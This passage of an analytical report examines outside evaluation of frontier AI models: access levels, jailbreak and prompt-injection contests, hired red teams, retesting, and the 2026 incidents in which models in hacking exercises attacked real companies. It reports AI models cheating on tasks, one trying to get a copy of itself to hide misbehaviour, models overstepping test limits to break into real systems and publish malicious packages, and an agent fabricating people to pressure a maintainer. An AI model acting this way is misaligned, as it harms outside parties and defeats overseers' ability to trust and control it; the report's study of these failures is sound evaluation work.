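Having more time does little to help testers who have the wrong kind of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the calculations inside the model. White-box access lets testers examine those calculations fully and retrain the model. A lab can give testers extensive access to a model but little information about it, such as its training data and the lab's own test results, or the reverse.

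| What the tester gets | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model with its safeguards on | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help? | What could someone do after defeating the safeguards? |
| A version that refuses nothing | How much could the model help a skilled attacker? | Is the model hiding some of its ability? |
| The model's written reasoning | Does a low score reflect inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance? | Does the reasoning leave anything out? |
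| The model's internals | How dangerous could someone make the model by retraining it? | How does the lab use and control the model? |
| Internal documents and interviews | Do the lab's own tests and controls support its claims? | Are the documents complete and accurate? |

Testing a model only with its safeguards on can badly underestimate the danger. If the model refuses 99 of 100 requests for help with a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguards usually work, but little about how much the model could help someone who got past them. A tester who also has a version with the safeguards off can measure both the model's ability and the protection the safeguards add. OpenAI gave both versions to the groups that tested GPT-5's biological and cyber abilities.

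Grey-box access, such as an interface that shows the probabilities a model uses to choose each word, can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to a question once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who can only ask the question 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of seeing that answer (1 − 0.999^1000), while a tester who can see the probabilities could find it after one query. The advantage is smaller for long answers because the same dangerous information can be worded in many ways.

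Written reasoning may be becoming less useful to testers. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model writes shorter, more compressed reasoning than its predecessor, which gives testers less to check. Those who relied on reasoning to tell whether a model was underperforming on purpose may need access to the internals of later models.

### What deeper access costs

Every extra kind of access gives a dishonest or careless tester more to leak. A version of a model that refuses nothing could help the tester, or a thief with the tester's password, plan a cyberattack. The probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs can help a rival work out its size and design. A report on weaknesses in a lab's safeguards would help anyone trying to get past them.

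Hurel and colleagues, who work with the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, sorted such dangers into seven categories after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The categories include theft of the whole model and more mundane dangers, such as accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that lasts longer than it should. Google supported the project, and labs have an interest in treating outside access as risky, but evaluators also took part in the workshops.

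An evaluator that works for several labs might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A lab may therefore see an evaluator's experience with many clients as a leak risk, although the same experience makes a computer security provider worth hiring.

Ordinary precautions can reduce many of these risks. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, records of which files a tester opened, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. An interface can also let testers examine a model's internals without giving them a copy of the model. But the lab's staff have to set up these precautions, supervise the testers and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. One employee who coordinates the testing can save the others some of that work.

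Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks, partly because labs already invite outside testing that no law requires. But this voluntary testing shows only that labs find the present, mostly shallow access worthwhile. A lab could sensibly let METR query a model for ten days and still refuse to let METR retrain it. There is also little public evidence on how often evaluators leak anything, so estimates of the security risk are mostly expert judgement.

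How much access a test should get depends on how the lab will use the result. Charnock and colleagues think that queries and minimal information may be enough for a minor update, and reserve the deepest access for cases such as a sudden jump in ability or a release that depends on the test's result. For a minor update, a lab could reasonably spend staff time on a longer test rather than on deeper access.

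### What outsiders still rarely see

Brundage and colleagues report that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. A few could test models early, usually only by querying them. Even those few rarely examined how a lab protected its systems, supervised its own use of AI or made decisions about risk. Most assessments described a model at one point in time, and labs often changed the model later without inviting the evaluators back.

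By late 2026, a few outside evaluators had gained more access to labs' internal information, but most had not. Charnock and colleagues wrote in their September paper on embedded assessments that most outside evaluations still gave no access to labs' live internal systems. METR is the clearest exception. It saw Mythos 5.1's written reasoning as well as Anthropic's benchmark scores, and its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information.

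According to Mowshowitz, that later assessment estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate required more than querying the model, because it depends on how Anthropic's researchers work and what slows them down. METR had deeper access but no control over the consequences of the assessment. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold in its safety policy, a decision Mowshowitz disputes.

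### What labs promise and what law requires

Labs' published safety frameworks leave them a lot of room to decide when to involve outsiders. Under OpenAI's framework, if the company decides a release needs deeper testing, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model "when available and feasible". OpenAI therefore judges both whether the test is necessary and whether it is practical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 25% for its commitment to having outsiders replicate evaluations. Other labs' frameworks promise outside evaluation where appropriate, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends it "in appropriate contexts".

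Some of this flexibility is reasonable. If only three groups can test for a particular danger and all of them are busy, a rigid promise would either delay a release or push the lab towards a less competent tester. But a lab can keep a flexible promise without hiring anyone. A stricter version could specify which results would trigger an outside test and require the lab to publish its reasons whenever it went ahead without one.

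The EU's code is more demanding. Companies that sign it must have outsiders test their models and give those evaluators appropriate access, information and time. Under the code, "appropriate" ranges from current best practice to more innovative methods, and Charnock and colleagues had to propose what each would involve. They interpret best practice as letting evaluators query the model and giving them minimal information. If regulators agree, a lab could meet the code's access standard without showing outsiders much more than it already does.

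Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly audit, which Charnock and colleagues cite in their paper on embedded assessments. The audit covers a lab's compliance with the law, so the auditor need not test a model. It could confirm that a lab followed its procedures while providing little evidence about whether those procedures would catch a dangerous model.

The EU code and the Illinois law both require outside checking, but neither requires a lab to outsource its own safety work. A lab could comply with both while relying only on its own employees' tests to decide whether to release a model, as long as outsiders also tested the model and audited the lab.

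### Whether outsourcing the work was wise

Records of who tested what can't establish whether the right people did the testing. The labs' 68% share of reported evaluations may look too high to people who worry that companies judge themselves leniently. It may look low to people who share Buck's view, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, that outsiders will produce only a small part of the facts in a good risk analysis. By that standard, a third of the reported evaluations is already a lot. The count would be the same whether labs keep tests in-house because they need inside knowledge, can't find enough outsiders, or prefer to control the results.

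*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* offers a better way to judge, applying nine criteria in two steps to find who is capable of developing an evaluation and who is suitable. The most capable developer may be unsuitable because of a conflict of interest. With gpt-oss, OpenAI was among the few able to run the test but also stood to gain from a reassuring result. Outside review was a sensible compromise, though the reviewers had to rely on OpenAI for the raw results.

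Selection bias also affects comparisons between outside and internal testers, as it does the insurance claims data on managed detection, because labs decide which tests to hand over and to whom. If a lab gives outsiders the well-defined tests and keeps the hard ones, they will look more reliable than they would on the rest of the work. They will look less reliable if the lab calls them in only when its own staff are stuck.

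A system card could help readers judge what outside testers add by reporting what the lab's own testers had already found. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. To judge how much the partner added, readers would need to know whether Anthropic's staff had missed the flaw in similar tests or had never looked for it.

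## What outside red teams and specialist testers find

The outsiders who test AI models include entrants in public contests, hired red teams, experts in fields such as biology, and occasionally employees of a rival lab. They differ in skill and in what they gain from finding a fault.

### Public contests

Gray Swan runs the best-known contests, on an online platform called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. Only about 3.4% of the attempts succeeded (more than 62,000), but contestants got every model to commit every kind of violation on the organisers' list. In a subset of the contest's data, a single query was enough for 20% to 60% of the listed violations, depending on the model, and ten queries were enough for nearly all of them on most models.

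The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In a later contest, 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read, such as web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes against 13 models. That is 3.2% of the 271,588 conversations, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that contestants submitted for judging. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but slight variations on one attack would have counted separately, so the contestants may have found far fewer than 8,648 distinct weaknesses.

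Contests can find talented people no lab would have thought to hire. The best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). But attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

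In a crowdsourced test, the number of people who succeed can drop quickly as the tasks get harder. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of these active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34%, or some 74 people, solved the last one.

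Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a contest offering $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Gray Swan also tests unreleased models for labs, including two of these sponsors, and recruits strong contestants for that work. It therefore gains from contests that find many weaknesses, while each sponsor wants its own model to do well.

### Hired teams

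Scale AI, which sells data labelling and red-teaming to labs, companies and governments, published a comparison of six models in November 2026. Its staff tested them with 1,849 human-written prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The most permissive model, which anyone can download, gave harmful answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading lab did so for less than 16%, and the best two for less than 1% (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*).

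An AI model did the judging, but the gap between 44% and 1% is too large to be explained by a few doubtful judgements. Each prompt was a single message, whereas Scale recommends testing models as coding agents that write and run programs. The test is therefore better at ranking how readily the models help than at measuring what an attacker could achieve with them. Scale has an interest in making the danger look serious, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025.

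OpenAI had four private red-teaming organisations test GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, and reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same safeguards and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block those too, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones, so a lab can fix everything its testers report and still have a safeguard that a skilled attacker could defeat within hours.

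The private firms have worked with OpenAI over many launches, so they know its rules and don't start from scratch with each model. But unlike the institute, they rely on OpenAI's repeat business for income, which gives them a reason to be thorough if OpenAI wants to hear about weaknesses and gentle if it doesn't.

Experts can nearly always break a safeguard eventually, so the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's staff have found weaknesses in every system they have tested. However, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. A red team that finds nothing should therefore report how many hours it spent looking, because finding nothing is almost no evidence of a strong safeguard after four hours but good evidence after 400.

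### Experts in biology and chemistry

Biologists write test questions, answer them to set a human baseline, and question models directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has examples of all three.

SecureBio supplied 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The median expert scored 22.1%, and every model OpenAI compared did better. In another test, 19 scientists with doctorates answered questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. They scored 54%, and every model did worse. The two results suggest different answers to whether the models have overtaken experts.

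The choice of human standard may be part of the explanation. The 22.1% is a typical individual's score, while the 54% is the score for the experts' consensus, and a group's agreed answers usually beat those of a typical member. Whoever chooses the standard can therefore change the conclusion even when the model's answers stay the same.

SecureBio also had open-ended conversations with two early versions of GPT-5.5. The models consistently recognised dangerous requests and gave only brief, general answers. SecureBio still concluded that their potential to help experts plan something sophisticated was a critical concern, partly because it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found no broad increase in dangerous biological abilities compared with a version of GPT-5 that refuses nothing.

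These findings are compatible because the American centre compared the new model with an earlier one, while SecureBio assessed how worrying the new model was in itself. A lab that commissioned only comparisons with its previous model could report a small increase in danger each time while the total kept growing.

Chemistry gets less attention than biology. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe and uses its biology tests to set the risk level for both fields. Gray Swan tests safeguards against chemical misuse, partly with attacks from its contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one attempt succeeds at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on Astra and 12 on Neon. Real attackers learn from their failures,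 so they may need fewer tries, but a lab may ban them before they get that far.

### Testing a rival's model

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, while its own o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude or o3 to cooperate with simulated misuse.

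Few vendors can match the skills of a rival lab's staff. A rival also has a commercial interest in finding faults, although each of these labs knew that the other was about to publish findings on its models in return. OpenAI cautioned against exact comparisons, because each lab knew its own models much better than the other's. A customer might see the 70% figure as admirable caution or as a sign that the model is not much use.

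The models were already public, so the exchange could not influence their release. Showing a competitor an unannounced model would be a much bigger commercial risk for a lab.

### What the lab has to supply

A red team needs to know what counts as a violation before it starts. Scale's graders judge how harmful a request is before they read the model's answer, because a harmless answer can make a harmful request look innocent. They then ask what the user would still have to do to cause harm. For example, a user who receives working code only has to find a target, but one who receives an explanation must also write the code. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure by the model.

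A vendor can write general rules, but the lab decides how much help its own users may get. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that the AI Security Institute used to test GPT-5.5. For earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute its internal policy guidance.

However, testers who use only the lab's definition cannot discover that it is too lenient. SecureBio has its own list of biology requests that a model should refuse, and GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of them with its safeguards on. In OpenAI's own tests, the model scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on severe biology requests and 0.970 on those with both good and bad uses. The requests differed, and SecureBio counted only refusals, whereas OpenAI also gave credit for safe answers. Both sets of results are correct, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would think the problem was nearly solved.

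Both sets of tests showed a change in the same direction, with Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. In SecureBio's test, Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The lab must also supply the right version of the model, since no outsider could build it. OpenAI has given the institute unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the option to have individual protections switched off. SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, so it planned to repeat its tests.

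The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. OpenAI recommends giving every model the same harness and budget in a comparison, but using the strongest credible setup to find out how much one model can do. For a test of safeguards, the tester should have the tools a real attacker would have.

In the contest with 13 models, the organisers switched off extended reasoning in most of them to be fair to models that lack it. That makes sense for a ranking, but it makes the results a poorer guide to how the models behave when customers leave reasoning on. OpenAI asks outside testers of its models' abilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, because many users will work that way.

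### One set of runs, three answers

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on how the evaluator interprets the finished runs. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same data.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
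|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose the model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, cheats five times and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the analyst discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above the 50% that the time horizon requires. Discarding runs also leaves less data. METR had no runs left for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

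METR normally counts cheating as failure. Having a rule in advance prevents an analyst from choosing the most convenient number afterwards, but the number can still be wrong, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR also thinks the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research work and could not fully automate AI research. Many competent firms could have run the tasks, but reaching a conclusion took METR's judgement, the model's unedited reasoning and facts that only OpenAI had.

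OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Other analysts could reasonably find the same incidents alarming. METR says that an ordinary test before release can't settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

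### Testing again after the repair

The AI Security Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI released the model anyway, and said the final safeguards had blocked every verified, high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns.

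Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. The people who had found the most serious known weakness could not confirm that it was gone. OpenAI had evidence from other outside testers, but it organised their campaigns and reported the results itself.

A proper retest repeats the old attack and also looks for new ones. The lab can repeat the old attack quickly and without help. For Astra, OpenAI reran cyber jailbreaks that testers had reported earlier, and none produced a working exploit that met its criteria. But a repair may stop one attack while leaving the underlying weakness, as the institute's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 suggest. Checking whether the weakness remains takes a fresh search by skilled people trying to beat the repaired system.

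A lab that hires a red team should reserve some of the team's time for testing the repaired safeguards. If the testers spend their whole contract on the original safeguards, the lab will release a system that they have never tested.

### Do outsiders find more than employees?

OpenAI reports that the four private firms that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met its criteria, while its internal searches found several techniques that got the model to help develop exploits. But much of the internal work used the model's private reasoning, the text of the safeguard policies and a lot of computing power. OpenAI also required the firms' jailbreaks to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model less capable, and some of the techniques found internally might not have met that standard.

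With GPT-5.6, outsiders did better. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found worked on 10% of a set of security tasks at first, and on none after repairs. The institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every round, though they too could see parts of the safeguards hidden from ordinary attackers.

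None of these tests gave employees and outsiders the same task with the same access and time, and none compared experts with a crowd in that way. A lab could run such a comparison by having its own red team and a vendor search the same model separately. Suppose the lab's team finds 20 weaknesses, the vendor finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The vendor has found half of the lab's 20. If it also found half of the weaknesses the lab's team missed, the model has about 30 in total (20 × 15 / 10). The two teams have found 25 of them, so about five remain undiscovered.

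A lab can estimate how many weaknesses a model has from the overlap between what its own team and a vendor's team find, just as ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are hard for both teams to find, which is likely when they have similar training. A lab would therefore learn more from a vendor whose methods differ from its own.

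## One testing vendor, four labs: the Irregular incidents of 2026

Irregular, a security startup with offices in Israel and the United States, tests how well unreleased AI models can hack. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during its exercises. All four labs had delegated similar tests to Irregular. The earliest known break-in happened six months before anyone noticed the problem.

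### What the models did

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. To measure the models' full ability, the labs turn off the safeguards that normally block help with cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises that went wrong. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude could reach the internet.

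Irregular had given one fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against the simulated company, found the real one online and broke into its systems, where it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third incident, an internal research model was attacking a machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then searched the internet for another target and broke into an unrelated company's application.

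OpenAI reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name. Maundrill (2026) reports in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* that a Meta model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used publicly exposed login details in the other two.

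### Who controlled what in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the simulated network. Each omitted checks that could have prevented the break-ins or exposed them sooner.

| Part of the test | Who controlled it | What went wrong | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anthropic | Wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag | Listing the permitted targets |
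| Simulated network | Irregular | Left routes to the internet open | Trying every route out before the test |
| Target's name | Irregular | Matched a real web address | Searching again for real matches before each run |
| Command for giving up | Anthropic | Failed when a model tried to use it | Testing the command |
| Transcripts and network logs | Both | Neither company noticed the break-ins | Watching the runs live |

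Some of the routes to the internet were harder to detect than others. Opus 4.7's own machine had a direct connection, so anyone could have found that fault by trying to open a website from it. But the internal research model reached the internet through the machines it was attacking, and Mythos 5 used login details it found during the exercise. A tester who checked only the model's own machine would have missed both routes.

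The faulty command for giving up contributed to a fourth incident. It happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the command, and tried seven more times. It then broke into an outside organisation's system.

In a later experiment, Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, and told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time. Anthropic would not have needed Irregular's help to give the model a working way to quit.

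Anthropic describes the open network both as a misconfiguration and as the result of a misunderstanding with Irregular, but these explanations place the blame differently. Irregular made a mistake if it knew the network should be closed, but if the two companies never agreed on that, both failed to specify the test. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures for evaluations that typically had internet access. Irregular now promises a clearer process for agreeing on each challenge's set-up, which also suggests a misunderstanding. Either way, Anthropic had not checked the network before describing it to its model.

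### Why nobody noticed

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

Even so, a vendor that runs enough tests should expect such failures. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If one simulation in 10,000 leads to a break-in, a batch of 5,000 has about a 39% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9999^5000). Spot checks would have been a poor way to find it, because catching faults this rare takes tens of thousands of rechecks.

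Automatic monitoring is more promising, but Irregular points out that existing tools also flag most of the attacks a model is supposed to make in a hacking exercise. That is a fair explanation for missing a suspicious command, but a less persuasive one for missing a connection to the outside world. If the network was meant to be closed, any traffic leaving it, other than messages to and from the model itself, should have raised an alarm regardless of its content.

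Irregular also worked quickly, with a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic's runs that ended in break-ins took 10 to 34 hours of active work. A 34-hour run with a 48-hour deadline would leave 14 hours to set up the test, check the network and read the results. The labs share responsibility for deadlines like that because they decide when to release their models.

Anthropic could have looked at the transcripts itself. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

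Anthropic began searching for incidents on 23 July because OpenAI had just disclosed that models in an in-house test had broken out and reached Hugging Face, which shows that testing in-house does not guarantee safety. Anthropic found the first three incidents within two days. It could search quickly because it had the transcripts, whereas Okta had waited weeks for its supplier's report.

The search still missed the January incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to find relevant transcripts overlooked some. Anthropic's staff found these in August while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The final count was seven runs in four incidents.

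### One faulty scenario or several?

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how widespread the fault was. Irregular says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the labs' later disclosures did not describe materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of the three incidents it reported in July involved a different fictional scenario.

Irregular's post concentrates on the exercise with the misnamed target, which affected several of its clients, including OpenAI. That exercise doesn't explain the malicious package or the attack that followed the 24-hour shutdown. Irregular also links only two real websites to the exercise, while Google alone counted three affected companies. The post attributes most of the problems to Irregular's controls on internet access, a broader fault than a badly chosen name.

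A lab would respond differently to each account. Irregular could withdraw a single faulty scenario and keep the rest, but if the network controls were faulty, the labs would have to recheck every exercise that relied on them. Anthropic's account is more convincing because Anthropic traced each incident separately and published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run. Irregular has a commercial interest in making the fault sound small, though Anthropic would also benefit if most of the blame fell on its vendor.

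### Who told whom

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known break-in by a Claude model |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its first three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
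| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 6 August | Press reports carry Meta's confirmation |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents |

Irregular learned of the problem from a client and told OpenAI two days later. It says it had notified all the relevant labs by the end of July. This is an advantage of sharing a vendor, because one lab's discovery reached its rivals in days.

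The public had to wait much longer for a full account. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company had declined to say whether the flaw had affected any other clients. Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then. It could have disclosed that a fourth client was affected without naming Google.

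Google thought the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed them in September, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) observes that the press had treated what was largely one supplier's problem as a series of separate breakouts. Irregular says it timed its own post to follow its clients' statements, out of respect for their processes. This left each client to decide when to disclose, even though Irregular knew the most about the shared cause.

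The arrangements for warning victims also seem to have been improvised. Anthropic contacted its three affected organisations directly and at first reached only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Google said that it had "ensured the three entities were made aware". OpenAI didn't specify in its account who notified the affected parties. Different labs' models had attacked the same misnamed site, and Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created during earlier break-ins. The site's owner might have received several warnings, or none if each company had left the job to another.

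### Bad supplier management or bad behaviour?

Constantin argues that the incidents reflect poor supplier management rather than what the models can do, because they came from one misconfigured environment and not from four labs losing control of four models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly blames the evaluation supply chain for all of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's July post also called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

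In September Anthropic changed its mind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concludes that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Much of the argument relies on resampling experiments, in which researchers rerun a model from a chosen point in a transcript after changing its input.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers showed the outputs of its actions one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model itself had concluded this after only 1% of its actions. The researchers then strengthened the evidence just before the point where the model committed to publishing the malicious package. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead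 about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. It abandoned its original route only when a message explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it. In reruns, it took some action against the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and an instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A list of permitted targets in Anthropic's prompt might therefore have prevented this incident, even with the network open.

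Anthropic also found a possible cause in its own training. When training the final version of Mythos 5, it left out some exercises meant to teach models to respect boundaries, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. Irregular could not have known about that choice or reversed it.

These findings come from Anthropic, which trained the models, and AI graders scored many of the experiments. But Anthropic could easily have blamed its vendor instead, so its criticism of its own models is fairly credible. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network. Treating the incidents as a supplier management failure therefore explains how the models got out, but not why they then attacked real organisations.

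Unlike Anthropic, Google has not called the behaviour misaligned. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, Gemini did no damage and stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. That is encouraging, but stopping once could be luck. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic reran that moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases.

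### The UK institute's open network

A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helps to distinguish bad behaviour from a bad test set-up, because the institute had deliberately connected its models to the internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

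Two of the 19 actions came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, and the other 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%. The five remaining models took no such actions in 44 runs. Irregular had no part in this test, so its mistakes can't explain Mythos 5's behaviour here.

The institute's test design contributed to the misbehavior, though. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders, and errors in some prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits. If Mythos 5 received more of the faulty prompts than other models did, the comparison would exaggerate the difference between them. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

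AISI caught the activity within three days, whereas the Irregular incidents had gone unnoticed for months. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute published its account a week later.

AISI is also an outside evaluator, so its faster response isn't evidence for keeping tests inside a lab. It had people watching the network the models ran on. But it was general security monitoring that caught the problem, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught it sooner.

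### When four labs share one environment

A shared test environment can fail less often than the labs' own and still create a new danger, because one fault can affect every lab at once. Suppose that each of four labs has its own environment, with a 2% chance of a serious fault in a given year. A specialist vendor's environment might have only a 1% chance, but all four labs would be using it.

| | Four separate environments (2% each) | One shared environment (1%) |
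|---|---|---|
| Average number of labs affected | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Chance that at least one lab is affected | 7.8% | 1% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 1.6 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

The shared environment is better on the first two measures, but the chance that all four labs fail together is more than 60,000 times higher. The figure for separate environments (0.02⁴) assumes that their faults are independent, which is too optimistic because the labs may use the same software or make the same assumptions about what a model can do. Even so, the risk of a simultaneous failure would usually be far lower than with one vendor.

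Whether that matters depends on how the harms combine. If each break-in harms one company and the harms just add up, the labs should prefer the shared vendor. But simultaneous failures are worse than separate ones if every lab loses its cyber tests just when several are about to release new models. They are also harder to notice, because a result that would look odd at one lab looks normal if every other lab's result has the same fault.

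The labs could each check the environment themselves and still keep most of the vendor's advantages. If each lab's check has a 90% chance of finding the fault and the checks are independent, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times. The chance that the fault exists and nobody finds it would then fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Only one lab needs to find the fault, if it tells the vendor and the vendor warns the others. The labs should use different methods, because four labs that all test only the model's own machine would miss the same hidden route.

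### What the companies changed

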